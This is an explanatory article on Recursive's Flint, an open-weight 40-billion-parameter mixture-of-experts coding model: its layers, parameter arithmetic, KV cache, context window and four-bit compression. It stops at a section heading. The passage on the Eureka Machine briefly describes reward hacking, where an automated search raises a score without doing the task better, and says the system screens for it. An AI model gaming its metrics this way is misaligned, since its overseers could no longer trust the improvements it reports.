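# Flint: Recursive's 40-billion-parameter coding model for laptops

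## What Flint is and the terms needed to judge it

Flint is a language model for writing and repairing software. Recursive, an AI start-up, released it on 21 October 2026 and followed it with Flint 1.1 on 2 December. Both versions have open weights, which means anyone can download the learned numbers that make up the model and run it on their own machine. The Apache 2.0 licence also allows commercial use. Flint is built for coding agents, programs in which a model reads files, edits them and runs tests until the code works. The best-known agents send the user's code to a much larger model in a data centre. Flint can do this work on a laptop with enough memory.

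Recursive's launch post, *Introducing Flint*, lists the usual attractions of local software: it works offline, the code stays on the user's computer, and nobody pays a fee to a remote service. Recursive is also fairly frank about the limits, advising users to break complex tasks into smaller ones with explicit instructions and warning that Flint may need more guidance than the larger closed models.

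The two most important numbers for judging Flint are its total of about 40 billion parameters and the roughly 2.5 billion it uses to produce each token (roughly, a short word or fragment of code). Using so few parameters per token reduces both the computation and the amount of data the processor has to fetch from memory. It doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold the model, because the next token may need any of the other 37.5 billion parameters. Flint is therefore a small model in terms of speed but a mid-sized one in terms of memory, and much of the confusion about its "size" comes from mixing up the two.

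### Recursive and the Eureka Machine

Recursive launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million in funding, at a valuation of $4.65 billion according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce, leads it with Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of Google DeepMind, and 杨 (2026), in *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布*, names Yuandong Tian, formerly of Meta, as another co-founder. The stated aim is AI that improves itself, beginning with the automation of AI research and moving on to other sciences. (Ricursive Intelligence, which makes the Ripple-65B model, is a different company.)

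Flint is Recursive's first model, and Recursive also treats it as a practical test of its automated research system, the Eureka Machine. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a post of 11 June 2026, describes how the system works. The system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result, and uses what it learned to pick the next experiment. It runs many such threads at once and combines the promising ones. The checking step is important because an automated search for a better score will sometimes find a way to raise the score without doing the task any better (a "reward hack"), and a small gain may be the luck of one run. The system screens for both before it counts an improvement.

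The results in that post were good but narrow. The system's best small language model reached 0.9109 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, after five minutes of training on a single GPU. The best earlier solution from a public collaboration reached 0.9372. On a second task, the system cut training time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. On a set of 235 GPU kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic, it closed 18% of the gap to an estimated optimum. Recursive picked these tasks partly because they have clear metrics and fast feedback.

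Building a 40-billion-parameter model offers much less of either. Training hundreds of full-size candidates to find the best would cost far too much, so Recursive writes that Flint's shape was "projected" to give the best mix of speed and coding ability among the shapes the system tried.

Recursive says that the Eureka Machine "helped develop nearly every part" of the process, and that creating the model from scratch took a small group of humans and AI agents under four months. This leaves unclear how much of Flint is the machine's work, because people could have made most of the important decisions or few of them. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, makes a stronger claim than Recursive does.

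In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a conference talk on 1 July, Socher (2026) also used the name "Eureka machine" for a system that would eventually make nearly all of humanity's future inventions. The system that worked on Flint is the more modest one described in the June post.

### Parameters, tokens and experts

A language model is a very long calculation that uses learned numbers, called parameters or weights. A layer that turns three input numbers into two output numbers has six weights, one for each pairing of an input with an output. For each output, the layer multiplies the inputs by the matching weights and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's outputs.

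Flint takes in and produces text as tokens. In a line of code, `return` might be one token, while a variable name such as `customer_invoice_total` might be four or five. Flint 1.1 has a vocabulary of 150,144 tokens, according to Local Model Watch's *「Flint-v1.1-GGUF」コーディングエージェント向けMoEモデル* (2026), a Japanese summary of the model card (the description Recursive publishes with the weights). To generate text, the model scores every token in the vocabulary, the software adds one of the higher-scoring tokens to the text, and the process repeats.

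Flint is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Most of its layers hold many small networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. By contrast, a dense model uses all, or nearly all, of its parameters for every token. For example, if an MoE layer has eight experts of 10 million weights each and runs two per token, it stores 80 million weights but calculates with 20 million. In Flint, a small component called the router picks six of 256 "routed" experts for each token, and one "shared" expert always runs.

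Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter. Flint therefore needs about 5 billion operations per token, compared with 80 billion for a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

In every MoE layer, the router chooses experts separately for each token, using patterns it learned in training. Those patterns need not match human subjects such as Python or databases, and two neighbouring tokens in one line of code can go to quite different experts. A Python programmer therefore can't just load a "Python expert" and leave out the rest of the model.

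All of an MoE model's parameters therefore have to be available, even though it uses only some of them for each token. *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash*, a guide from Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, covers a larger MoE model. That model has 428 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token. The guide tells users to allow at least 256 GB for Unsloth's four-bit version, whereas a dense model with 23 billion parameters would take up about 12 GB at four bits each.

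Recursive's figure of 2.5 billion active parameters for Flint includes the output layer but not the full embedding table. The embedding table holds one row of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary, and the model needs only one row for each token it reads. The output layer has to score the whole vocabulary each time the model predicts a token. Without the output layer, Local Model Watch gives about 2.2 billion for Flint 1.1. Other developers may count differently, so a comparison of two MoE models by active parameters can be off by a tenth or more.

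### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A model runs in two phases. During prefill it reads the prompt, and during decode it writes the answer token by token. For example, a user might paste in a 10,000-token file and get back a 300-token fix. In prefill, the software can push many hundreds of the 10,000 tokens through the model together. Each weight fetched from memory is used for the whole batch, so speed is usually limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. In decode, each token depends on the one before, so for a single user the machine has to fetch the active weights again for each of the 300 tokens. Speed is then usually limited by how fast data can travel from memory to the processor.

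An MoE design saves memory traffic mainly during decode. At four bits per weight, Flint reads about 1.25 GB of weights for each new token, while a dense model of 40 billion parameters would read about 20 GB. During prefill of a long prompt, the tokens together use nearly all the experts, so the design mostly saves arithmetic.

Speeds in tokens per second usually describe decode alone. Recursive's launch chart averages speed over a 128,000-token session but excludes prefill, so it doesn't count the time before the first word appears. A user who gives an agent a large codebase may wait some time for that word. Flint also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the model card for version 1.1 recommends allowing at least 32,768 tokens of output, including reasoning, for hard problems. Generating that many tokens takes more than four minutes at 125 tokens per second, Recursive's figure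 for Flint 1.0 on an M4 Pro MacBook Pro with little text in the context.

Decode also depends on the KV cache. A model's attention layers relate each new token to earlier ones, so when the model reaches a call to `parse_date`, they can use the function's definition from 3,000 tokens back. To avoid recalculating everything about the earlier text at each step, the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token, called "keys" and "values" (hence "KV"), and rereads them. In a layer that covers the whole text, a 50,000-token session needs fifty times the cache of a 1,000-token one. The cache takes up memory on top of the weights and slows decode as it grows. Flint limits this growth by having most of its attention layers cover only recent tokens.

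### Quantization

Flint's full version stores each weight in BF16, a two-byte number format, so its 39.8 billion weights take up about 80 GB, more memory than most laptops have. Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so a weight of 0.137 might be stored as 0.125, using a scaling factor shared by a block of neighbouring weights. At four bits per weight, the model needs about 20 GB, plus some memory for the scaling factors and any parts left at higher precision. Each rounding error is small, but the combined effect of billions of them on the model's coding has to be tested.

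NVFP4 is Nvidia's 4-bit number format. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on personal computers. GGUF files come in several precisions, so saying that someone ran "the GGUF" doesn't tell the reader which precision they used. For Flint 1.1, the group ggml-org has published GGUF files in BF16, an 8-bit version, and a roughly 4-bit version called Q4_K_M, which Local Model Watch calculates at 4.71 bits per weight. Q4_K_M and NVFP4 round the weights differently, so, as Local Model Watch points out, an accuracy test on one does not directly give the accuracy of the other.

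### Harnesses and tool calls

A model by itself only produces text. To act as a coding agent, it needs a harness, the software that gives it access to tools, files and a command line. Claude Code, Cline and Codex are well-known harnesses.

Suppose a user asks for a fix to a failing test. The harness sends the model the request and a list of the available tools, with the exact name and arguments of each. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run the test. The harness runs the test and sends back the error message. The model then makes more tool calls to read the file named in the message, change a line, and run the test again. When the test passes, the model writes a short closing message instead of another tool call, and the loop stops.

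Small errors can break the loop. If a tool in the harness takes an argument named `path` and the model writes `file_path`, the harness may be unable to carry out the request, even if the intended edit was good. Every harness has its own tools and names, so a model trained on one set may make mistakes with another. Each round also adds text to the session, which increases prefill and enlarges the KV cache.

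For the same reason, a benchmark score measures a model and a harness together. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves in a single attempt. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, results vary from run to run, so testers often average several runs. If a model solves 120, 124, 118, 122 and 116 of 200 tasks in five runs, its average pass@1 is 60%. Recursive averaged at least five attempts for its launch scores.

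### From Flint to Flint 1.1

If the "under four months" of work ended with the release on 21 October, work on Flint began no earlier than late June, after the first results from the Eureka Machine. Users soon complained about the model's tool calls. Recursive released Flint 1.1 on 2 December, six weeks after the first version, and describes it as better at agentic coding, using tools and working with different harnesses.

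Flint 1.1 kept the pretrained base of Flint 1.0, and Recursive redid only the post-training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text and code. Post-training follows and shapes how the model behaves, for instance how it follows instructions and how it words a tool call. Flint 1.1 should therefore need the same memory and run at the same speed as 1.0 in the same file format, on the same machine and with the same software. Benchmark scores and behaviour in a harness do not carry over from 1.0, and a complaint from October may no longer apply.

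### Who produced the evidence

The evidence on Flint consists of the published design, tests of the compressed versions, calculations and measurements of memory and speed, benchmark scores, behaviour in use, and the licence. Recursive is the main source for the design, the compression tests and the benchmark scores. For example, all six scores that Local Model Watch lists for Flint 1.1 are Recursive's own measurements.

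Memory is the easiest for outsiders to check, since the file sizes are public and the rest is largely multiplication. Measuring speed requires a particular machine and particular software, and the best-known figures again come from Recursive. Constantin also relays a figure from Nvidia, which found that code from the Eureka Machine made Flint 55% faster on Nvidia's RTX Spark computers. Nvidia sells those computers and has invested in Recursive, so it is only partly independent. Recursive has tested Flint's behaviour across several harnesses. Users who report on its behaviour have no stake in the result, but they seldom record their exact settings. Anyone can check the licence, since its text is public.

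Flint's weights are open, so anyone with a suitable machine can rerun most of Recursive's tests. Outsiders are least able to check the claim about the Eureka Machine, because no one can tell from the weights whether a person or a program came up with the design.

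## The published architecture, layer by layer

Flint is a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for models that write text from left to right. It has 49 layers, two dense and 47 MoE, and every token goes through all of them in order. Local Model Watch took this specification from the model card for Flint 1.1. The specification should also hold for Flint 1.0, since Recursive did not redo the pretraining. 杨 reported the same total size and numbers of experts for 1.0 in October.

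That specification omits the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent a token as it passes from layer to layer, and the width of each expert. The published totals suggest 2,048 and 512, respectively. The configuration file that comes with the weights could confirm or correct these inferences. The description below uses both figures, and the discussion of the parameter count explains the reasons for them.

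### From the embedding table to the output layer

The software looks up each token in the embedding table and gets a list of 2,048 numbers. This list depends only on the token, so `return` starts out with the same numbers in a Python function as in a JavaScript one.

Each layer then changes the list in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward step, which contains the experts, works only on the token's own list. Each step calculates a correction and adds it to the list, so the output of layer 49 is the original row plus 98 corrections. If the training went well, the list for `return` by then reflects which function it is in and which variables are in scope.

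The output layer uses this list to score each of the 150,144 entries in the vocabulary as a possible next token. It holds a row of 2,048 weights for each entry, multiplies the list by that row, number by number, and adds up the results. With the sampling settings on the model card, the software then keeps at most the 20 highest-scoring tokens and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores.

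At this width, the output layer has about 307 million weights, roughly an eighth of those Flint uses for each token. Because that is a large share, Recursive compressed this layer to four bits along with the rest.

### Attention over 513 tokens or the whole text

In the attention step, the layer turns each token's 2,048 numbers into three kinds of shorter list, called queries, keys and values. A query works like a search term, a key like the label on a file, and a value like the file's contents. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token and takes in most from the values of the tokens whose keys match best.

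In symbols, with *q* for the query and *kⱼ* for the key of token *j*, the share of attention that token *j* gets is

aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √128) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √128)

Here q · kⱼ means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The denominator sums over every token the layer can reach, so the shares add up to one. Each query and key is 128 numbers long, and dividing by the square root of 128 keeps the scores in a moderate range. The layer then averages the values of those tokens, using the shares as weights.

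Flint does this 32 times in parallel in every layer. Each search is called a "head" and has its own learned way of making queries. The 32 results, of 128 numbers each, form a list of 4,096 numbers, and a final set of weights reduces the list back to 2,048.

Flint uses grouped-query attention, with 32 query heads but only four key and value heads, so eight query heads share each set of keys and values. The KV cache stores only keys and values, so this sharing makes it an eighth of the size it would be if each query head had its own set.

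Of the 49 layers, 14 use full attention, which covers the whole text. The other 35 use sliding-window attention, which covers 513 tokens, the current one and the 512 before it. If a function's definition is 3,000 tokens back, only the full-attention layers can look it up directly. Information can still travel further than 512 tokens through the sliding-window layers, because each layer works on lists to which earlier layers have added information. In principle, 35 such layers in a row could carry information across 17,920 tokens, though most of the detail would probably be lost. Flint doesn't need to carry information that way because it also has full-attention layers.

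The counts don't show the order of the two kinds of layer. Most developers who mix them use a regular pattern, with one full-attention layer after every few sliding-window layers.

### The router and the experts

The feed-forward step follows attention. In the two dense layers, it is one ordinary network that runs for every token. In the 47 MoE layers, the router first picks six of 256 routed experts.

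The router is a small part. It holds one row of weights for each expert, and scores an expert in the same way as the output layer scores a word. If *x* is the token's list and *rᵢ* the router's row for expert *i*, then the score is sᵢ = rᵢ · x. The layer takes the set *T* of experts with the highest scores, runs them, and mixes their results:

y = S(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in T

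gᵢ = c · f(sᵢ) / Σ f(sⱼ), summed over the experts j in T

*S* is the shared expert, *Eᵢ* is routed expert *i*, and *gᵢ* is that expert's weight. The function *f* makes all scores positive, and *c* sets the sum of the weights. The choice of *f* and *c* varies by model. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture*, a diagram of an Alibaba model in the same size class, shows a softmax router, in which *f* is the exponential function and the weights add up to 1. It also shows a learned gate on the shared expert. Marin 535B-A23B, an open model whose design Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, uses the sigmoid function for *f*, which maps every score into the range from 0 to 1, and its weights add up to 2.5.

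The choice of *f* changes how a layer weights the experts it picks. If two chosen experts have scores of 2 and 1, the exponential function gives them 73% and 27% of the weight, while the sigmoid gives them 55% and 45%. A sigmoid router therefore tends to weight its chosen experts more evenly.

Neither Recursive's launch post nor Local Model Watch's account of the model card describes Flint's variant. Its formula should be in llama.cpp's public code, though, because Recursive says llama.cpp can run the model, and any program that runs it has to use the right formula.

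There are about 369 billion ways to choose six experts from a layer of 256. The main attraction of having many small experts instead of a few large ones is that the model can combine them much more finely for the same amount of calculation. *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) traces the field's growth from a handful of experts per layer to nearly 900. Flint's 256 is ordinary for a 2026 model.

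If the router happens to pick an expert often early in training, that expert improves more than the others, so the router picks it even more often. In the worst case, many experts learn almost nothing and just take up memory. Developers therefore push the router towards using all experts about equally. Marin's team did this with quantile balancing, which works directly on the router's scores. Recursive has not said what it did for Flint. Anyone with the weights could check how evenly Flint uses its experts by running a large sample of code through the model and counting how often the router picks each of the 12,032 routed experts. If a few hundred experts accounted for most of the picks, much of Flint's memory footprint would be waste.

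### Counting the parameters

Flint 1.1 has 2.5 billion active parameters with the output layer and 2.2 billion without it, so the output layer has about 0.3 billion. Dividing that by the 150,144 entries in the vocabulary gives a width of about 2,000, and the nearest commonly used size is 2,048.

This method is rough because both counts are rounded. The true difference could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 billion, so widths of 1,536 and 2,560 would also fit. The total parameter count narrows the possible widths. Of Flint's 39.8 billion parameters, 2.5 billion are active and another 0.3 billion are in the input embedding table, which the active count leaves out. The remaining 37 billion must be the routed experts that a token doesn't use, 250 in each of 47 layers.

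In most recent models an expert consists of three tables of weights. Two of them widen or narrow the token's list to the expert's own width, and the third brings the result back to the model's width. An expert thus has 3 × model width × expert width parameters. With a model width of 2,048, the expert width comes out at 512.4, almost exactly the round number 512:

47 × 250 × 3 × 2,048 × 512 ≈ 37.0 billion

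With a model width of 1,536, the expert width would be about 685, and with a model width of 2,560, the expert width would be about 409. Neither looks likely, because developers usually choose multiples of 64 or 128, which run well on GPUs.

Arcee's Trinity Mini has a width of 2,048, which offers some further support for the same width in Flint. Lockwood's notes on the Trinity family list the model with 32 query heads, four key-value heads, a head size of 128 and two dense layers at the start. Flint matches all of these, though the position of its dense layers is unknown. The evidence for an expert width of 512 is a little weaker, because an expert with two tables and a width of 768 would have the same number of parameters, although two-table experts are now rare.

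Calculating the model's total parameter count from both widths requires one more guess, the width of the network in the two dense layers. The table uses Trinity Mini's value, 6,144.

| Part of Flint | Calculation | Total (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 47 layers × 256 (6 active) × 3 × 2,048 × 512 | 37.85 | 0.89 |
| Shared experts | 47 × 3 × 2,048 × 512 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
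| Attention | 49 × 2,048 × (4,096 + 512 + 512 + 4,096) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Routers | 47 × 2,048 × 256 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Dense layers' networks | 2 × 3 × 2,048 × 6,144 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Output layer | 150,144 × 2,048 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Input embedding table | 150,144 × 2,048 | 0.31 | one row |
| Sum | | 39.64 | 2.37 |
| Published | | 39.8 | about 2.5 |

Both sums fall short of the published figures by roughly 0.15 billion. Since the gap is about the same in both columns, the missing parameters are probably in a part that runs for every token. A shared expert twice as wide as a routed one would fit very well, adding 0.148 billion and bringing the sums to 39.8 and 2.5 billion. Much wider dense layers could also explain the gap. Either way, it is under half a percent of the model, so the widths of 2,048 and 512 are probably correct.

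Routed experts make up 95% of the parameters that Flint stores, but well under half of those it uses for each token, slightly less than attention. This limits the savings from running fewer experts per token. Running three routed experts per layer instead of six would cut active parameters by about 0.44 billion, or 18%, and would probably make Flint noticeably worse.

### The KV cache

For each token, a layer stores one key and one value for each of its four key-value heads. Each has 128 numbers, and at 16 bits a number takes two bytes:

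2 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 2,048 bytes per token and layer

The software has to keep the keys and values from the 14 full-attention layers for the whole text, which takes a total of 28,672 bytes per token. This cache needs about 0.29 GB for a session of 10,000 tokens and 7.5 GB for 262,144 tokens.

The 35 sliding-window layers need to keep only the last 513 tokens, so their combined cache never exceeds 37 MB. If all 49 layers used full attention, the cache at 262,144 tokens would take up 26 GB, more than the weights at four bits. With 32 key-value heads as well, it would take up about 210 GB. Using sliding windows and fewer key-value heads makes long sessions possible on a laptop and reduces how much decoding slows as a session gets longer.

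The cache's size depends mainly on the number of full-attention layers, each of which takes up 0.54 GB at 262,144 tokens. Making the sliding window four times as long would add only about 110 MB. Recursive could have saved more memory by using fewer full-attention layers. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with five sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer and a window of 128 tokens. At that ratio, Flint would have about eight full-attention layers and a 4.3 GB cache. But it would also have fewer layers that can retrieve information from far back in the context, and a coding agent often needs such information.

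MiniMax's M2 model, by contrast, has full attention in all 62 layers, with eight key-value heads in each, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. It therefore has 496 key-value heads whose cache grows with the text, compared with 56 in Flint. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters and normally runs on servers, where memory is less of a constraint.

### 512k or 262,144 tokens

Published figures differ for Flint's context window, the longest text it can handle at once. In the launch post for Flint 1.0, Recursive wrote that the model supports up to 512k tokens and recommended staying within 256k for the best results. The model card for Flint 1.1 lists 262,144 tokens for the prompt and output combined.

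The card's figure is the same as the recommended one, because "256k" here means 256 × 1,024, or 262,144. The limit did not shrink between versions, since 杨 already gave 256K for Flint 1.0, also covering prompt and output. Most likely, 262,144 is the normal setting and 512k is the most a user can extend it to. Other models work this way. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide to running a much larger model, lists a native context of 262k tokens and a setting that extends it to a million.

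Stretching is possible because of how models represent position. Many use a method called RoPE, which rotates the numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. The match between a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens. A model trained only on short texts has not been trained on the angles that correspond to large distances, and tends to do badly on them. One remedy is to rescale the angles so that longer distances fall within the range covered in training. According to its model card, *agnes 2.5 flash base* uses a rescaling method called YaRN with a factor of 16 to extend its window from 64K to 1,048,576 tokens.

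Another approach is to switch to longer texts at the end of training. Xiaomi's team pretrained MiMo-V2-Flash at 32k tokens and later extended it to 256k. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that avoids part of the problem by using RoPE only in its sliding-window layers, where no distance can exceed the window. Marin's full-attention layers also omit RoPE. Recursive has not said which of these methods it used to reach Flint's 512k context, or how much accuracy Flint loses between 256k and 512k.

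Even the 262,144-token figure is only a limit on capacity, and the model card for 1.1 warns that accuracy may vary with length and task. None of the six benchmarks in the launch post's overview is a dedicated test of recall over long texts, so there is little evidence of how well the model recalls them. For planning, 262,144 is a safer figure than 512k. A user who reserves the recommended 32,768 tokens for the answer has 229,376 left for the prompt, including everything the agent has read so far. At the full 512k, the cache alone would take 15 GB.

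### Flint beside other recent designs

The natural comparison is Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. (It is no longer the newest of its line. llama.cpp added support for Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December, according to Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026).)

Like Flint, Qwen 3.6 has 256 routed experts and one shared expert per MoE layer, and its width of 2,048 matches the width inferred for Flint. Qwen runs eight routed experts in each of its 40 layers, while Flint runs six in each of its 47 MoE layers, out of 49 layers in total. A token therefore passes through 320 routed experts in Qwen and 282 in Flint. If Qwen's experts are also 512 wide, they come to 32.2 billion parameters, which fits its total. Flint would then be a deeper version of much the same design, with fewer experts running per layer.

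The models also differ in vocabulary size. Qwen's vocabulary has about 248,000 entries, so its output layer needs about 0.5 billion weights, against Flint's 0.3 billion. If both developers count active parameters the same way, this accounts for about 0.2 billion of the half-billion gap in active parameters. A smaller vocabulary generally splits the same text into more tokens, because fewer long words and code fragments have their own entries. A model can therefore write more tokens per second and still take as long to finish a file. Whether this happens with Flint depends on how well its vocabulary suits code, and a user could check by counting the tokens in the same source file under both models.

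The largest difference is in attention. Ten of Qwen's 40 layers have full attention. The other 30 use a method called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of the whole text in a fixed amount of memory and updates it at each token. Flint's sliding-window layers keep the last 513 tokens exactly and drop everything older. Both methods stop most of the cache from growing. The summary can carry traces of something 50,000 tokens back, but it is less exact than the window. Both models rely on their full-attention layers for precise lookups over long distances, and Flint has 14 of these to Qwen's ten.

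Two larger models have three sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer. NVIDIA's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports this ratio for StepFun's model, and Dial reports it for Marin.

| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Active share | Limited-memory layers per full-attention layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 35 | 3 | 8.6% | 3 (Gated DeltaNet) | *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture* |
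| Flint 1.0 and 1.1 | 39.8 | 2.5 | 6.3% | 2.5 (window of 513) | Local Model Watch |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 197 | 11 | 5.6% | 3 (sliding window) | NVIDIA |
| MiniMax M2 | 229.9 | 9.8 | 4.3% | none | Raschka |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 309 | 15 | 4.9% | 5 (window of 128) | *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 535 | 23 | 4.3% | 3 (window of 2,048) | Dial |

Flint uses a smaller share of its parameters per token than Qwen does, but a larger share than any of the server models, as one would expect. On a server, adding experts that mostly sit idle makes a model more capable with little extra computation, but on a laptop each added expert takes up memory that the user's browser and editor also need.

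Some of these models also have an extra component for multi-token prediction, which predicts several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them together. Step 3.5 Flash predicts three at a time, and NVIDIA credits this for speeds of 100 to 300 tokens per second. Qwen 3.6 has an optional version. The GGUF release of Flint 1.1 doesn't include this component, so it runs without the speedup.

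Flint contains little that is new apart from its exact proportions. Small experts, a shared expert, grouped-query attention and a mix of sliding-window and full attention were all common in open models by early 2026. Any originality is in how Recursive chose the proportions.

### How the Eureka Machine chose the shape

Recursive says it searched for an architecture that would run faster on local hardware by using fewer parameters per token. The Eureka Machine started from a baseline with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, and "explored different expert configurations and widths". The configuration that became Flint "was projected to offer the best combination of speed and coding performance" of those tested. Recursive doesn't name the baseline, but its total and active parameter counts match Qwen 3.6's.

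Compared with the baseline, Flint has 14% more parameters in total but uses 17% fewer per token. At four bits per parameter, the larger total takes about 2.5 GB more memory. The smaller active count could by itself speed up decoding by at most about 20% when the context is short. Recursive claims that Flint runs up to twice as fast as similar models, so most of that advantage must come from elsewhere, chiefly compression and the software that runs the model.

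Recursive has not published the configurations it rejected or the method behind the projection, so outsiders can't fully judge the evidence that this shape is the best one.

Developers usually project how a design will perform at full size by training small versions of it, measuring how their error falls as they grow, and extending the curve. This works quite well for a model's average error in predicting the next token. It is less dependable for coding, where a model may fail nearly every task at small sizes and improve abruptly later. Recursive doesn't say in the post whether it projected next-token error or coding performance, or how small the test models were. It also doesn't say whether it timed each design on a real laptop or estimated the speed from the number of bytes to fetch.

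Choosing the "best combination" also requires deciding how much speed to give up for accuracy. Suppose one design writes 125 tokens per second and solves 58% of some set of tasks, while another writes 110 and solves 60%. The choice depends on whether two more percentage points matter more than 15 more tokens per second. Either someone at Recursive or something in the Eureka Machine's instructions determined that weighting, and a different one could have produced a different Flint. Memory use also has to be weighted, and a search that put more weight on 24 GB laptops would probably not have produced a bigger model.

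The post mentions expert configurations and widths as part of the search but doesn't mention varying the attention layers, so the 35 to 14 split and the window of 513 tokens may have come from the baseline or a human decision. Liquid AI's search for its own laptop model seems to have gone further in that respect. *LFM2-24B-A2B* describes a model with 24 billion total and 2.3 billion active parameters, based on a search that had real hardware "in the loop". The resulting design uses short convolutions, which mix each token with a few close neighbours, in most places where Flint has attention. The two automated searches had similar aims but produced quite different designs, and each may have found the best of the designs it covered.

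Flint's benchmark scores also can't show whether its architecture makes it better at coding. If Flint beats Qwen 3.6, better training data or more training on coding tasks could just as easily be the reason. To isolate the architecture's effect, someone would have to run an ablation, training two models on the same data with the same recipe and changing only the architecture. Recursive has not released one for Flint.

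Marin's team, by contrast, works in public. Before a big run, it registers a forecast of the model's final error, and it streams the training live. Dial reports that two earlier MoE models, with 129 billion and 67 billion parameters, both came within 1% of their targets. Outsiders can therefore judge how far to trust the team's projections. For Flint, they have only the winning design and Recursive's statement that the forecast favoured it.

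Dial also shows how small tests shaped the final recipe. In one, the team trained an MoE model of width 1,024 and changed only how fast the embedding table learned. At the normal rate, the largest spike in the training signal was about six times the median. Raising the rate by 20% increased that to about 60 times the median, and raising it by 40% increased it to about 700 times. The normal rate had looked fine but was close to the point where spikes grew sharply, so the team moved the embedding table to a different training method.

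Dial is also open about how much circumstances shaped Marin's design. The team had 768 GPUs and a December deadline, so its top priority was training efficiency on those machines, ahead of inference speed. It also preferred to stay close to its earlier models, because any large change would have made its evidence of stable training less applicable. The result is a wide and shallow model, with 48 layers of width 6,144. Flint has one more layer and is probably a third as wide. Marin also has no dense layers at the start, while Trinity has two or more.

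Flint's shape is still a reasonable choice. It is close to designs that already work, and moving from 3 billion to 2.5 billion active parameters is a sensible trade for a machine whose memory is slow but fairly large. Only Recursive can check at present whether it is the best such trade, as claimed. Other groups could test the claim by training small models with Flint's proportions and with those of the 35-billion-parameter baseline on the same data.

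## How the weights were compressed to four bits

Recursive says that after Flint was trained, the Eureka Machine searched for a way to store its weights in much less space while preserving the model's abilities. This produced a version in NVFP4, a four-bit format. Recursive compressed even the output layer, which most developers leave uncompressed, and then trained the compressed model to behave like the original.

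### How NVFP4 stores a block of weights

In NVFP4, one of the four bits gives the sign and the other three give the size, which can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The format divides each table of weights into blocks of 16 and gives every block its own scale. To recover a weight, the software multiplies its 4-bit value by its block's scale.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.12. The simplest method maps that weight to 6, the largest value available, so the scale is 0.12 / 6 = 0.02. Five of the block's 16 weights might then come out like this:

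| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Nearest 4-bit value | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | 6.00 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 0.098 | 4.90 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 0.047 | 2.35 | 2 | 0.04 |
| −0.031 | −1.55 | −1.5 | −0.03 |
| 0.004 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The second weight loses 18% of its value because the format has nothing between 4 and 6. A single very large weight does more harm. If the largest weight were 1.2 instead of 0.12, the scale would be 0.2, and every weight smaller than 0.05 would become zero. Small blocks limit the damage to the 15 other weights in the block. The older MXFP4 format has less precise scales and uses blocks of 32 (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026, *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*).

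Each scale takes eight bits, or half a bit for each of the 16 weights that share it, so NVFP4 needs about 4.5 bits per weight. Each table also has one 32-bit scale, which adds almost nothing.

Developers can reduce the rounding error by choosing scales more carefully. *Four Over Six* (Cook, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping a block's largest weight to either 4 or 6, whichever gives the smaller error. In a June 2026 post on its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, NVIDIA gives the example of a block containing 10, 20, 30 and 40. If 40 maps to 6, then 30 lands at about 4.6 and rounds down to 4, an error of 13%. If 40 maps to 4, all four numbers are stored exactly.

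A smaller rounding error doesn't always make a better model. NVIDIA tried a method that cut the error in the weights by a further 27% and found no consistent gain on benchmarks. Recursive's launch post doesn't explain how it set Flint's scales, but the accuracy tests matter more than the method.

### Checking the 71% reduction

Constantin reports that, according to Socher, compression made the model 71% smaller with barely any loss of quality. Flint takes up 79.6 GB at 16 bits per weight, so a 71% reduction leaves 23.1 GB, or about 4.64 bits per weight. Storing every weight at 4.5 bits would take 22.4 GB, a reduction of 72%. Socher's figure is therefore plausible and leaves room for a few parts at higher precision. For example, keeping only the input embedding table at 16 bits would make the reduction 71.3%.

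This is fairly aggressive compression. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra shrank by only 69%, from 1,121 GB to 352 GB, because NVIDIA left its attention layers and several other parts at 16 bits. If Recursive had also left Flint's attention weights at 16 bits, Flint would have shrunk by about 70% at most, so Recursive probably compressed most of those weights too.

### Why Recursive compressed the output layer

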